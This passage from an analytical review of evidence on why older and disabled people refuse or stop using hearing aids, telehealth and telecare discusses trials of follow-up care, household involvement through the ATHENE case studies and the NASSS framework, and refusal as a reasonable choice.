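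Most of these trials also tested teaching people to manage their hearing loss, whereas the audiologists recommend follow-up, such as phoning someone after a week, learning that the left aid rubs, and getting her back in to change the tip. A committee of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for the NHS, looked for trials of monitoring and follow-up for new hearing aid users and found none that were relevant. Most people in the comparison groups also had a professional fitting with some instruction, so the trials tested whether more help is better than some help.

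These are good reasons not to reject the second view, but they don't support it. If poor preparation explained most non-use, 37 trials of better preparation would probably have produced a clearer result than one set of videos. The kind of support researchers tested up to 2016 is unlikely to greatly change how much people wear their hearing aids.

Calvert, Broome and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for an updated review, also titled *Interventions to improve hearing aid use in adult auditory rehabilitation*, which they expect to complete by February 2027. They will give priority to use beyond 52 weeks, since people need hearing aids for years. They will also label each programme by how it tries to change behaviour, using nine categories such as education, training and persuasion. If there are enough trials, they can then check, for example, whether programmes with hands-on training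 do better than those without it. They describe these comparisons as exploratory, because programmes that include training may differ in other ways.

They will count anyone who wears an aid at least once a week as a user. By that standard, many of the part-time wearers in the Welsh surveys would be successes. For hours of use, they will accept both people's own reports and the logs that many hearing aids keep. The logs don't depend on memory, but they record when an aid is switched on, even if no one is wearing it.

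### What happens without an audiologist

Over-the-counter hearing aids offer another way to find out what professional help contributes, because buyers can set them up themselves. Americans have been able to buy them since 2022. UCSF's *Why It's Still Hard to Get the Right Over-the-Counter Hearing Aid* (2026) reports that buyers now have more choice and lower prices but still face significant barriers to adopting and using the aids. Several teams have randomly assigned people either to fit their own aids or to see a professional.

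*Self-Fitting Versus Professional-Fitting Hearing Aids* (Albazee, Alismail and colleagues, 2026) combined seven of these trials, with 1,092 people, and found no clear difference in how much people benefited from their aids or how much they used them. The largest trial, with 584 people, found that self-fitting was "noninferior" at six weeks and six months, according to the review *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors*. This means that the results were not worse than an audiologist's by more than the researchers considered acceptable.

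These results seem to count against the second view, since it is hard to blame non-use on a lack of help if people do just as well alone. But Albazee and colleagues warn against concluding that the two approaches are equivalent. The trials' results varied far more than chance would explain, and the certainty of the evidence was very low. When they left out one South African trial, the remaining trials showed significantly more use with professional fitting. Leaving out a trial after seeing its result is a weak basis for a conclusion, but it does show that the overall finding depends heavily on that one trial.

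People who fitted their own hearing aids could sometimes get help too. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the South African trial, which had 68 participants, they could contact remote technical support after the first two weeks. The trial therefore partly compared two kinds of support.

Unlike most studies, *The Effects of Service-Delivery Model and Purchase Price on Hearing-Aid Outcomes* (Humes, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) included a group with placebo hearing aids. People who chose their own aids did only slightly worse than those who had an audiologist's full care. When those who had chosen their own then received four weeks of that care, their results improved. This suggests that professional help can still be useful after a few weeks of managing alone, although some of the improvement may have come from four more weeks of practice.

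### Why half an hour of help made no difference

*Hearing Aid Service Models, Technology, and Patient Outcomes* (Wu, Stangl and colleagues, 2025) compared three levels of help for Americans aged 55 to 85 with mild to moderate hearing loss who had never worn hearing aids. After six weeks, a phone app prompted participants repeatedly for a week to report how much they had used the aids in the situations they had just been in. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant would report wearing the aids all the time, calculated from the paper's published odds.

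| Level of help | Who set the aids, and how | Time with an audiologist | Chance of reporting constant use | Same, counting people who withdrew as non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full care | Audiologist, adjusted individually and measured in the ear | About 93 minutes, a visit after one week, and more on request | 89% | 87% |
| Brief help | Audiologist, who chose one of four presets | Up to 30 minutes, plus a hearing test and up to two 15-minute visits | 72% | 64% |
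| No help | Participant, who chose one of the same four presets | None | 77% | 64% |

People who received full care did clearly better. They also scored about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale covering benefit, remaining difficulty and satisfaction. Wu and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of 0.3 would matter to patients. People who received brief help did no better than those who received none. In HearingTracker's *Audiologist Care Outperforms OTC in Hearing Aid Outcomes, New Study Finds*, the researchers suggest that 30 minutes and a couple of short visits were too little to deal with whistling or a poor fit in the ear, which usually need more hands-on work.

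That may be right, but the hearing aids themselves could also explain the result. The people with full care got more counselling and follow-up, but they also got aids that an audiologist had adjusted to their own ears. Those with brief help had only four presets. If the adjustment made the difference, the trial supports the matching view at least as much as the second view. Half an hour of an audiologist's time had no detectable effect for people whose aids had the standard presets, which is some evidence for this explanation.

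The result has other limits. The trial ended after about seven weeks, so it can't show whether the advantage lasted. When people looked back over their use on a standard questionnaire, the gap between full care and no help was smaller and no longer significant. Participants knew how much help they were getting, but Wu and colleagues told them that the trial had only one group, which probably made them less tempted to report good results out of gratitude or bad ones out of disappointment.

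A newer trial from China gives more direct evidence that support matters. According to Live Well News' *Over-the-counter hearing aids worked better for older adults* (2026), researchers at Shandong University gave over-the-counter aids to 322 people aged 50 and over. Some had help from a family doctor, some from an audiologist working remotely, and the rest set up the aids alone. Both groups with help reported more benefit than the group without, and the gap lasted a year. They also wore their aids more and were more satisfied. The help cost a few hundred dollars or less for each year of healthy life gained.

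A family doctor usually knows much less than an audiologist about programming a hearing aid. If patients still did better with a family doctor's help, the benefit may have come from simpler things, such as showing them how to put the aid in and encouraging them to keep trying. That is what the second view predicts. But the participants knew whether they had help and rated their own benefit, so those who had a doctor's attention may have rated it more highly. The summary of the trial gives the direction of the differences but not their size, so it is unclear how much extra wear the help produced.

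The Chinese and American results may not conflict. Support might help more in Chinese community clinics, where patients may have less experience with such devices, than among American volunteers who had a manual, a quick-start guide and a website. The trials also ran for very different lengths of time, and so far fairly simple help has raised use in the year-long trial but not in the short one.

### Getting a device and getting used to it

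The largest difference in use comes from one of the smallest trials. *Early detection and management of hearing loss to reduce dementia risk* (Yu, Pavlou and colleagues, 2025) reports on TACT, a trial of 58 people recruited from London memory clinics. All had hearing loss and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia. They would probably find it harder than most people to remember a new daily routine.

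Half of the participants had four sessions of help, at home until the pandemic forced the team to continue remotely. First, a researcher discussed with them what they wanted to hear better. An audiologist then fitted the hearing aids and worked out how each person could use them in their daily routine. In the third session they reviewed progress, and in the last the audiologist refined the settings. Participants could also contact the team between sessions.

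After six months, 18 of the 24 people the researchers could still reach in this group (75%) used their aids every day, compared with five of 23 (22%) in the control group. The gap of 53 percentage points is very large for this field, and the low end of its confidence interval was 29 points.

But most people in the control group had no new hearing aids to use. They also had four home visits, but these covered diet, exercise and other aspects of healthy ageing. For their hearing, the team sent each person's test results to their family doctor and suggested a referral. Only six of the 29 ended up with hearing aids, compared with 24 of 29 in the other group. The trial mainly shows that people are much more likely to use hearing aids if somebody brings them to their home than if their doctor gets a letter suggesting a referral.

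Comparing only the people who received aids would help isolate the effect of support. In the control group, six people received aids and five used aids daily. If the five were among those six, about 83% of the control group's recipients used their aids daily, which is no worse than the 75% in the supported group. Six people are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and anyone who got through the referral process was probably keen to have the aids. Still, there is no sign in these numbers that the extra sessions kept people wearing aids they already had.

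This suited the trial's purpose. Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether a larger study of hearing aids and dementia was feasible, and for that they needed two groups with very different levels of use. They also counted any use at all as "daily use." By the stricter standard of at least four hours a day, the figures were 54% and 13%.

### FAMOUS and the when-then plan

FAMOUS, Munro and colleagues' ongoing trial, is a much better test of follow-up. Everyone in it was offered hearing aids for the first time, and the two groups differ in the care they received around and after the fitting. The team randomly assigned 36 NHS audiology services to provide either structured care or their usual care for three months. Patients at the same service therefore got the same type of care, and no audiologist had to switch between the two.

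The structured care has four steps. At the first appointment, the patient and the audiologist list situations where the patient would like to hear better, such as phone calls with a granddaughter or conversations with friends at the pub. At the fitting, the patient gets a booklet with a checklist and a diary for recording use and any problems over the first 12 weeks.

At the same appointment he makes a when-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. He ties putting in his hearing aids to something he already does every day. In Munro and colleagues' example, he plans to put them in when he goes into the kitchen to make his morning tea. Making tea then reminds him at a particular moment, so he doesn't have to decide afresh every morning, as he would if he had only resolved to wear them more. The plan is meant for people who are willing to wear their aids but never quite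 get round to it, and it won't help much if the aids hurt.

The third step deals with that. The clinic phones every patient seven days after the fitting. If he is wearing the aids for less than an hour a day, or if a problem such as discomfort is stopping him, the clinic invites him back. At six weeks, he and the audiologist review the plan. They reinforce it if it is working, and write a new one if his routine has changed. They can also plan for difficulties, such as what he will do when the pub gets too loud.

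The main outcome is how many hours a day people say they wear their aids 12 months after the fitting. The results were due in December 2026. At the end of November the trial registry ISRCTN (2022) still listed the study as ongoing, with no results.

Recruitment was difficult. Munro and colleagues originally wanted 23,400 patients, assuming that one in five would report their use at 12 months. In April 2025 they cut the target to 10,800, and they ended up with 11,733. At the expected response rate, that would give about 2,350 answers, half as many as planned. This does limited harm because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so each extra one adds little information. A rough calculation from the team's own assumptions suggests that the smallest difference they could reliably detect would rise from about an hour a day to a little under 70 minutes. Losing whole clinics would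 do more harm, and Leverton and colleagues mention that some sites withdrew.

The low response rate is more worrying because non-users are probably underrepresented among those who reply, as in other hearing aid surveys. This would distort the comparison if it happened more in one group than in the other. Structured care might keep struggling patients in touch with the clinic, so that more of them reply and lower their group's average. Alternatively, patients who have spent 12 weeks filling in a diary may feel that they ought to be wearing their aids, and round up their hours. The team couldn't hide from patients or staff which kind of care each patient was getting.

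If structured care raises use by an hour or more, the audiologists' case will be much stronger than it is now. The trial can't show which step was responsible, though, so a service that can only afford the phone call will still have to guess whether the call is enough. A result of no difference would be harder to interpret, because patients under usual care were also offered a follow-up appointment, typically six to 12 weeks after the fitting. Only services that already offered follow-up could take part. FAMOUS can therefore show whether earlier and more organised follow-up works better than the ordinary kind, but it can't show how either compares with no follow-up at all.

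The plan in FAMOUS is also an agreement between the patient and the professional. A partner's role in the trial is to fill in a questionnaire after a year about living with someone who has hearing loss. The partner may be the one who has to repeat things and who notices that the aids aren't being used, but none of the four steps requires anyone to ask the partner what the hearing aids are for.

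## Third view: devices fail when the household is left out of the decision

On the third view, people give up many devices because a service chose them with one person in mind, when using them takes several. A man can put in his own hearing aid, but much of the equipment that councils and clinics install in homes depends on other people too. A frail woman may need her daughter to fasten the blood pressure cuff, and her pendant alarm is of little use unless somebody with a key can come when she presses it. The remedy, on this view, is to bring those people into the decision before anyone installs anything, and to keep them involved afterwards.

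In this argument, the household includes people who live elsewhere, such as a daughter who visits every morning or a neighbour who keeps the spare key.

### Forty homes in London and Manchester

The most detailed evidence comes from ATHENE, a British research project that ran from 2010 to 2013. *What is quality in assisted living technology?* (Greenhalgh, Procter and colleagues, 2015) describes its three stages. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who made telecare and telehealth equipment or ran the services that supplied it. They then studied 40 people aged 60 to 98, nearly all with several illnesses, in poor areas of London and Manchester. Finally, they held ten workshops with 61 users, carers, service staff and equipment designers.

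The researchers usually visited each home three times, for one to four hours. Participants showed them round, and some kept scrapbooks or photographed their days. A questionnaire would probably have missed some of what the researchers saw, such as emergency cords that people had tied up out of the way.

The suppliers and service staff already knew that the user rarely decides alone. *Technology as system innovation*, by Sugarhood, Wherton and colleagues, reports that they described adoption as a process that took months or years and often depended on relatives, friends and neighbours, who might each wonder whether the device would make work for them or cost them money. Existing help could also make a device pointless. If a son already phones his mother when her tablets are due, a machine that reminds her adds very little.

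Nine of the 40 people studied in *What matters to older people with assisted living needs?* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2013) had conditions that telehealth could in principle monitor, such as lung disease or high blood pressure after a stroke. Only three of the nine, including Bonnie, used telehealth regularly and as intended. Walter was among the other six.

### Walter's ten o'clock readings

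Walter was 72 and had chronic lung disease. He lived with his friend Christine, her partner Phil and their four children in a small, cluttered house. A telehealth service had supplied him with a blood pressure monitor, a thermometer, weighing scales and an oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood.

He needed Christine's help to take the readings, and the service wanted them by ten each morning. But his breathing and his incontinence kept him awake at night, so he got up late in the morning, after Christine had gone out. They used the equipment six or eight times in all. It was still in the house about a year after it arrived, because nobody had come to collect it.

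The family wanted other things more than the telehealth kit, which had cost several hundred pounds. Walter had fallen three or four times in his bedroom and would have liked a pendant alarm. Someone had mentioned one, but it never came. Christine and Phil wanted a wide gate in the back fence so they could bring the car close to the house for him on cold, wet days. They were also paying £13 a pack for incontinence pads, and he sometimes used two packs a week. When Christine tried to get the pads on prescription, a nurse asked her to write down what he drank and to try to measure his urine. She wrote down what she could, and the nurse told her he didn't qualify.

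Training would not have solved the problem with the readings, because Walter and Christine could use the equipment when they were both up and at home. The service could have found the clash by asking them about their mornings, and a noon deadline might have removed it.

But the case also fits the matching view. The scales and thermometer did not seem to suit Walter's illnesses, and he was often too tired and unmotivated to keep to any routine. He also thought the equipment was meant to save health professionals' time, and he couldn't see that it did. He might have given it up even with a later deadline.

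### What Carol did every morning

Bonnie, who was 81, called her telehealth equipment a "Godsend". She lived alone with lung disease, heart disease, diabetes, poor sight and anxiety, and her daughter Carol came in twice a day. *The Day-to-Day Co-Production of Ageing in Place* (Procter, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2014) describes one of Carol's mornings.

A recorded voice asked for the daily measurements at ten o'clock, the hour Walter and Christine could not manage. Carol had filled the insulin pen the night before, in case she couldn't come. She moved the day's tablets from two boxes into one her mother, Bonnie, could open. She got the scales out from under the chair and helped her mother balance on them, then undressed her to put on the blood pressure cuff. Before leaving, she put lunch in the microwave and set it, so Bonnie only had to close the door.

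Carol liked the oximeter because its readings often helped her persuade her mother that there was no need to panic. But she had to be there to take them, so the equipment gave her more to do. She was on first-name terms with the woman at the monitoring centre who received the readings. Elizabeth, another participant with lung disease, found the staff distant and got no useful feedback from them. She gave up on the equipment, saying it "just got on my nerves every morning".

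The clinic receives Bonnie's weight and blood pressure but no record of the work Carol does to produce them, so a nurse might reasonably conclude that Bonnie copes well with the equipment. If Carol fell ill, the readings would stop, even though neither Bonnie nor the devices had changed.

That is a real risk, because many of the family carers in ATHENE were past retirement age and in poor health themselves. One woman in her nineties had recently nursed her son through cancer treatment. *Integrating Perceived Psychosocial Outcomes Into the Assessment of Telecare Acceptability*, a 2026 survey of carers in Slovenia, cites an estimate that unpaid carers provide 80% of all care in Europe.

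When a carer doesn't live nearby, the monitoring centre has to do some of this work by telephone. Procter and colleagues describe a Mrs Jones, whose readings suddenly stopped. Staff took some time to find out that she was in hospital. When she came home and the readings still didn't resume, staff made more calls to her family and learned that the equipment was upstairs and she could no longer climb the stairs, so an automatic reminder to take her measurements would not have helped.

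### Jam-jar lids and blue tape

The ATHENE researchers use the French word bricolage, which means making do with whatever is at hand, for the family work of adapting devices. The person who does it often knows the user well. Nadine, 90, had come home to a sheltered flat after a stroke. Visitors kept brushing against the emergency button by her front door and setting it off, so her son taped a jam-jar lid over it. Molly, who was blind, kept pressing the wrong buttons on her remote control and losing the television altogether. Her son Gary covered every button except channel and volume with cardboard and blue tape.

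To adapt equipment well, a person has to understand what the user wants, know what is available, have some technical skill, and be able to come back when something changes. Two couples in the study had nobody who could do this. Both partners in each couple were seriously ill, and they had few friends and no relatives in Britain. A service that relies on families to adapt its equipment will help people in this position least.

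Families can also make mistakes with devices. The jam-jar lid stopped the false alarms, but Nadine was left without any alarm she could easily use, because the emergency cords in the flat were out of her reach and the warden who came to install a pendant alarm had not brought the right lead. Gary didn't know about software that might have let his mother use her computer again. Other participants said their children had bought them gadgets, or thrown gadgets away, without finding out what their parents wanted.

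It is also unclear how far bricolage helps keep telecare in use. Procter and colleagues write that successful use of assisted living technologies often depends on it. But in their 2013 paper on the same 40 people, Greenhalgh and colleagues say they rarely saw it with assistive devices, and that people mostly adapted things like computers and kitchen equipment. Families might plausibly adapt telecare just as successfully if manufacturers made it easier to alter, but the study doesn't show that adapted telecare stays in use longer.

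### The six ARCHIE principles

Two of the researchers reread the interviews, case studies and workshop summaries, and asked what good telehealth or telecare would look like. They and their colleagues arrived at six principles whose initials spell ARCHIE. The examples below apply the principles to Walter.

- Anchored: everyone involved understands what matters to the user. Walter wanted to get outside for a cigarette or to the pub for a pint, and none of his four devices helped with that.
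- Realistic: the plan allows for illnesses that get worse, and for the tiredness and poor concentration that make devices harder to use.
- Co-created: users and carers keep changing the arrangement together with the service. Christine could have asked for a later deadline.
- Human: staff stay in frequent, informal contact, so that people feel able to report a problem.
- Integrated: everyone knows what the others are doing. Whoever arranged the telehealth kit would have heard about Walter's falls and the missing pendant.
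- Evaluated: the service learns from what happens. Somebody would have asked why the readings had stopped, and would have collected the kit or changed the routine.

Workshop participants gave examples of what a service can miss. An occupational therapist pointed out that a large dog can upset a bed sensor, and that a heat alarm is a poor choice for someone who cooks with a wok. She thought staff treated telecare like a prescription, when they needed to keep going back. Mrs K, who was 80, said people got about five minutes of explanation and were lost. She wanted someone to return after a week or a fortnight and talk it over with a cup of tea. The second view also recommends return visits, so her evidence supports both views.

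Nobody has compared a service that follows the ARCHIE principles with one that doesn't. The researchers began the workshops by presenting problems from the case studies, which probably encouraged people to ask for more personal attention. Following the principles would also be expensive. Greenhalgh and colleagues acknowledge that services would have to change how they buy equipment and how their staff work together. If each home needs several extra visits, a service with a fixed budget will reach fewer homes, and ATHENE did not measure whether the benefit of those visits would justify reaching fewer people.

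### How NASSS uses complexity

Much of the same team later studied why whole programmes fail. In *Beyond Adoption* (2017), Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues set out a framework called NASSS (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). They based it on 28 earlier frameworks and six British programmes they followed for up to three years.

People who use NASSS judge whether a programme is simple, complicated or complex in each of seven areas, or domains. A simple domain has few parts and behaves predictably. A complicated one has many interacting parts, but people can work it out with enough effort. A complex one keeps changing in ways nobody can fully predict. The table shows the two extremes.

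| Domain | What people ask | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | How stable and well understood is the illness, and what else is going on in the person's life? | Well understood and predictable | Poorly understood, unpredictable or high risk |
| Technology | Is it dependable, and how much help do users need? | Works off the shelf with brief instructions | Needs advanced training and close links to other systems |
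| Value | Is it worth making, and worth having? | Clear benefit and a sound business case | May be unsafe, ineffective or unaffordable |
| Adopters | What must staff, patients and carers do? | Little or nothing new | Patients make difficult judgements, and several carers coordinate |
| Organisation | Can the service change, and does it want to? | Spare resources and wide support | Severe shortages and powerful opponents |
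| Wider context | Do the law, funding and professional bodies allow it? | Rules and funding already in place | Unresolved legal problems or open opposition |
| Change over time | Can the device and the service adapt? | Easy to adapt | Rigid |

Questions about the household fall mainly under adopters. One is what the technology requires of family and friends. It may need no carer, one carer who is available at the right time, or a network of carers who coordinate. Walter's kit needed one carer at the right time, and Christine wasn't available.

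The framework's main prediction is that programmes with complexity in several domains will rarely, if ever, become a normal part of a service, while merely complicated ones can do so with difficulty. One of the six cases was GPS trackers for people with cognitive impairment who wandered from home. Staff considered 11 people eligible, seven agreed to have a tracker, and three were still using one at the end of the 18-month study. Every tracker needed a lot of adjustment, both to the device and to the routines of the people around the wearer. Seven people are too few to give a useful abandonment rate, but the case does show how much work the trackers required.

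The study comes closer to a comparison with two software products that both helped relatives and friends share the care of one person. A small company developed the first after one of its staff had cared for someone. It planned to sell the product to care organisations and didn't expect families to need training or support. Fewer than five families ever used it actively. A carers' charity designed the second with carers, tried it with selected families, invited people to use it and set up a helpdesk. More than 1,000 families were using it when the paper appeared.

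This fits the third view well, but the charity could also reach thousands of carers by post, and people may have trusted it more than an unknown company. The helpdesk might have mattered more than the design. Two products are too few to separate these explanations.

Pendant alarms fit the prediction less well. They were the only device for patients in widespread use in the study, even though almost all the wearers had multiple, complex needs and the alarms usually relied on relatives or neighbours who could respond. Both areas had long-established alarm services with a named care team. A good local service may make up for a lot of complexity in people's lives. If so, it matters more which domains are complex than how many are.

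### Has anyone tested the predictions?

The researchers used the six programmes to build NASSS, so it is no surprise that it fits them. They also shared a draft with teams running ten other programmes, but describe this as a brief test of face validity, which means whether a tool looks sensible to the people using it. They say they don't think firm predictions are possible. The same researchers also carried out the first empirical application of NASSS, again with six programmes, in *Analysing the role of complexity in explaining the fortunes of technology programmes* (2018).

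The ratings depend heavily on judgement, and someone who knows that a programme failed may be more likely to rate it as complex. A convincing test would need people to rate, say, 40 programmes before the programmes start, put the ratings away, and check two years later which programmes had survived.

Shin, Hamovitch and colleagues (2025), in *The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time*, found 57 studies that had used the framework by the end of 2022. Researchers applied it after the event in 33 of them, in advance in 15, during the programme in eight, and at several points in one.

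Even the 15 mostly show how people can plan with the framework, not whether its predictions are right. A Swedish team, for example, used it on a planned computer dashboard for schizophrenia care, found complexity in several domains, and concluded that they needed a clearer account of the costs, benefits and risks before deciding whether to continue. That is a sensible use of NASSS, but it can't show whether the dashboard would have failed without the framework. Shin and colleagues add that NASSS doesn't offer solutions to the problems it identifies. A companion tool does suggest next steps, but only four of the 57 studies had used any part of it.

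The review gives limited support to the idea that households are the main obstacle. Forty-seven studies reported barriers in the organisation, such as too little staff time or poor equipment, and 46 reported barriers among adopters, though these concerned staff more often than patients. But many of the studies collected information only from staff, who may know little about what happens in a patient's home.

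More recent work is a weak test for the same reason. *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* (2025) used the seven domains to organize both its interview questions and its results. Researchers who ask about seven kinds of problem are likely to find most of them.

### How often is the household the reason?

ATHENE can't give a rate, because the researchers recruited the 40 people through health services, social care and charities rather than at random. Most were much sicker than the average owner of a pendant alarm.

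Even within the study, the household explains only some of the failures. The 2013 paper gives reasons for four of the six people who weren't using telehealth as intended. Only Walter's case is clearly about other people's time, because his carers were not free at the right time. Rhoda found the equipment uncomfortable and difficult, which fits the matching view. Thennan couldn't understand the automated messages, which suggests either poor design or too little explanation. Elizabeth was irritated by the routine and got nothing back from the staff.

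The cases give strong evidence that many devices need several people's work, but much less evidence that leaving those people out of the decision makes devices fail. Bonnie's equipment seems to have lasted because Carol was skilled and could be there at ten, whether or not anyone had consulted her first. A conversation with Christine would have revealed the problem, but if the service could not move its deadline, the conversation could only have helped by leading to a decision not to install the kit.

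Some devices stay in place even though nobody consulted the person who lives with them. Bilal, a 70-year-old participant who had had a stroke, had smoke, heat and carbon monoxide sensors in his flat, and nobody had involved him in the decision to install them. He didn't have to do anything to them from day to day. But a device like this can need the user's attention when its battery runs down. Elsie, who was 82, heard a beep for months before she realised it came from her carbon monoxide alarm. She couldn't change the battery, so she put the alarm behind a cushion on the settee. She reported it two weeks before Christmas, and the service came in January.

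Consultation therefore probably matters most for equipment that needs someone else's help at a particular time. Some of that help may have become unnecessary since the early 2010s, as more devices send their readings automatically, but a woman who can't balance on the scales still needs someone to hold her.

### Later reviews and trials

The broadest recent review of telecare reaches conclusions similar to ATHENE's. In *Understanding how, for whom and under what circumstances telecare can support independence*, Fothergill, Hayes and colleagues (2025) examined 32 studies of alarms and sensors published from 2004 to 2023. They conducted a realist review, which tries to explain why something works for some people and not others rather than calculate an average effect. They found that services often supply telecare as a standard package without understanding what the person prefers, so many people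 don't use it, stop using it, or use it in their own way.

The 2013 ATHENE paper is one of the sources for that finding, so this support is not fully independent. The review also reports that some older people felt relatives and social services had pressed them into accepting telecare, and that this made them feel frail. This is a warning for the third view, because if a service invites a worried daughter to help decide, she may override her mother's wishes.

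*Hearing Aid Adoption is Associated with the Type of Significant Other* (Ellis, Singh and Launer, 2022) cites earlier work in which patients who came to hearing clinics with a partner or other companion had greater odds of getting hearing aids and were more satisfied with them. But these patients may already have been keener on hearing aids, or under more pressure at home to get them. In either case, the association would not show that inviting more companions would help.

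Trials could settle whether involving the household matters, but few have compared involving it with leaving it out. In the British ATTILA trial, researchers randomly assigned people with dementia to receive either a full range of telecare or only basic alarms and a key safe. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well-being* reports that the trial followed their family carers for two years. Both groups had the same kind of needs assessment by a professional, so the trial compared amounts of equipment and can't show whether involving the family makes a difference.

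The inconclusive Canadian trial by Mortenson and colleagues varied how much carers took part, but therapists also visited the negotiated group more often. A better trial would give both groups the same number of visits and involve carers in the decision in only one group. It would also have to record how much work the carers did, because a device should not count as a success if keeping it in use exhausts the carer.

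## Fourth view: refusing or stopping is often a reasonable choice

The first three views disagree about what goes wrong when people don't use a device, while the fourth holds that often nothing has gone wrong. A man who sends back a box of sensors may have understood exactly what they do and decided he didn't want them. A service that counts every unused device as a failure assumes that the supplier, rather than the user, was right about whether it was needed.

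If that assumption is often false, a low rate of non-use isn't always a good sign, because a service could achieve it by pressing people to keep equipment they don't want.

### A more neutral word

The word "abandonment" suggests that somebody behaved badly or something went badly. Lauer, Rust and Smith proposed "discontinuance" instead in the title of a 2006 report. The ATOMS Project's *Appendix B* lists the report among the publications of an American research programme on the effects of assistive devices.

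Riemer-Reiss and Wacker, in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, also use the newer term "discontinuance", but they still describe it negatively, as "a waste of functional abilities". That may be true of a student who stops using software she needs, but not of one who has found something better.

The ATOMS Project noted that researchers often overlook the negative effects of assistive technology. It began studying bifocals for this reason, and one of its students examined whether wearing them is associated with risk factors for falling. If a device can do harm, some people are better off when they stop using it.

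### Which reasons a provider should try to prevent

People stop using devices, or refuse them, for reasons that call for different responses. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reason | Example | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | A man's ankle heals and he puts away his crutches | Collect the crutches |
| A better alternative | A woman replaces her pendant alarm with a watch that can call for help | Check that the watch works where she is likely to fall |
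| A finished task | A student stops using dictation software after her last exam | Nothing |
| Threat to identity or independence | A man leaves his walking frame at home because it makes him feel old | Offer other designs, and accept a refusal |
| Dislike of being watched | A woman unplugs the movement sensor in her hall | Explain who sees the data, offer to collect less, and accept a refusal |
| Preference for human help | A man would rather phone his nurse than send her readings | Keep the nurse available |

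Nobody should try to prevent the first three, but someone should check that the recovery is real and the alternative works. The other three are harder to handle. A provider can't reasonably try to stop people from valuing their privacy or liking their nurse, but it can avoid forcing an unnecessary choice on them. If the woman with the sensor objects only to her son seeing when she gets up at night, the service may be able to stop sending him the data.

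### The people who said no

Some of the best evidence on refusal comes from the Whole System Demonstrator, a large randomised trial of telehealth and telecare in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham. Staff visited 9,214 people at home to explain the equipment and check whether they were eligible, and 3,384 of them (37%) did not join. *An Approach to Assess Generalizability in Comparative Effectiveness Research* reports that, for the telehealth part of the trial, the team had written to 15,171 people and only 5,279 had agreed to a visit.

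Sanders, Rogers and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring barriers to participation and adoption of telehealth and telecare*, interviewed 19 people who had declined after a home visit and three who had joined and then left. Many had thought carefully about how the equipment would affect their daily lives. One woman with diabetes looked after her mother and her grandchildren, and preferred to keep her illness in the background. She knew she would have to test her blood every day, and pictured coming home from her mother's to "do the machine".

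A blind man had arranged his life so he could manage his condition himself, with aids such as a telephone with big numbers. The telehealth unit would have required his wife, who disliked technology, to enter his readings through the television. It was meant to support independence, but it would have made him more dependent on her.

Others were happy with the care they already had. The wife of a man with heart and lung disease could ring a nurse she knew, who would come round or give advice. She wondered whether anyone would be at the other end of the telehealth system. The parents of a disabled woman turned down telecare because somebody was always with her.

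People had some reason to worry about losing their existing care. One man who left the trial said his specialists had discharged him once he joined. He also had false alarms from faulty readings, and the experience caused him great stress. A woman who left was happier going back to fortnightly appointments with her community matron.

Sanders and colleagues found that people worried less about privacy than about having to dwell on their health. But their convenience sample had only 22 people, 13 of them from Newham. The trial itself may also have put some people off, since they had to agree to join before learning whether they would get the equipment straight away or a year later. Most of what the interviewees said, though, was about the equipment and their care.

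### What a device says about its owner

An 84-year-old man told the interviewers that he appreciated the offer but would "feel more crippled" with the equipment. He and his wife still went out shopping, where they saw other old people hobbling along and wondered how old they were. More training would not have changed his mind, because he objected to how the equipment would make him feel.

Hocking (1999) had made this argument about assistive devices in general. She noted that most advice on preventing abandonment concerned training and follow-up, as if people gave up their devices because they lacked skill or confidence. She argued that abandonment also depends on whether people see themselves as disabled, and on their wider sense of who they are. A walking frame, for example, can make people look disabled, to themselves and to others, when they may not accept that they are.

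The argument is plausible but easy to apply too widely, because almost any refusal can be attributed to identity afterwards, even one that was really about price. It is more convincing when people bring up identity themselves, as the 84-year-old man did.

### Joyce and Lily

For *Making Telecare desirable rather than a last resort* (2016), Bentley, Powell and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the north of England who might benefit from telecare because of their age, health or living arrangements. The interviewees either didn't use telecare or strongly disliked the emergency cords that came with their housing.

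Joyce, who was 76 and lived alone, had thought carefully about getting an alarm and decided against it. She had worked as a health visitor and knew what alarms were for. After falling on the steps outside her house, she asked her doctor how to avoid another fall, and she went to exercise classes to keep mobile. She thought she would use an alarm too rarely to justify the cost, which started at about £4.80 a week, but she would reconsider if she had a stroke or a fall from which she couldn't get up.

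Her plan had two weaknesses. She had stopped carrying a mobile phone in a pouch round her neck because the risk seemed low, and she would already need the alarm during the fall that would change her mind. Still, she knew what she was turning down, and she said she would listen if her sons suggested an alarm.

Lily was 82, widowed, and had trouble getting about. After a stay in hospital she refused a free six-week trial of telecare. She thought it would make her feel old and be like having Big Brother watching her, and she had heard about alarms going off by accident. Cost bothered her too, but when her children offered to pay, she still said no. She also expected wires trailing round the house, and didn't know she could wear the alarm on her wrist. Her refusal was partly a considered choice and partly due to not knowing what was on offer.

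Lily was the only one of the 22 whom the service had recorded as refusing telecare. The rest had never been referred for it, and about half had never considered it for themselves. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people imagine telecare than of why they turn it down. Bentley and colleagues still conclude that services should respect a decision not to use it. They cite research suggesting that people who decide for themselves to have telecare are much more likely to accept it once it is in their homes.

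### What did refusers give up?

Whether a refusal is reasonable depends partly on how much the device would have helped. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reports the Whole System Demonstrator's telecare results for 2,426 people with social care needs, about half of whom were in the telecare group. Over 12 months, 46.8% of the telecare group went into hospital, compared with 49.2% of the group receiving usual care.

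The difference was not statistically significant. If 49 in 100 people would go into hospital without telecare, the data are consistent with anywhere from about 43 to 51 going in with it. Deaths and moves to a care home did not clearly differ either, but only about 3% of each group moved into a care home, so the trial could easily have missed an effect on those moves.

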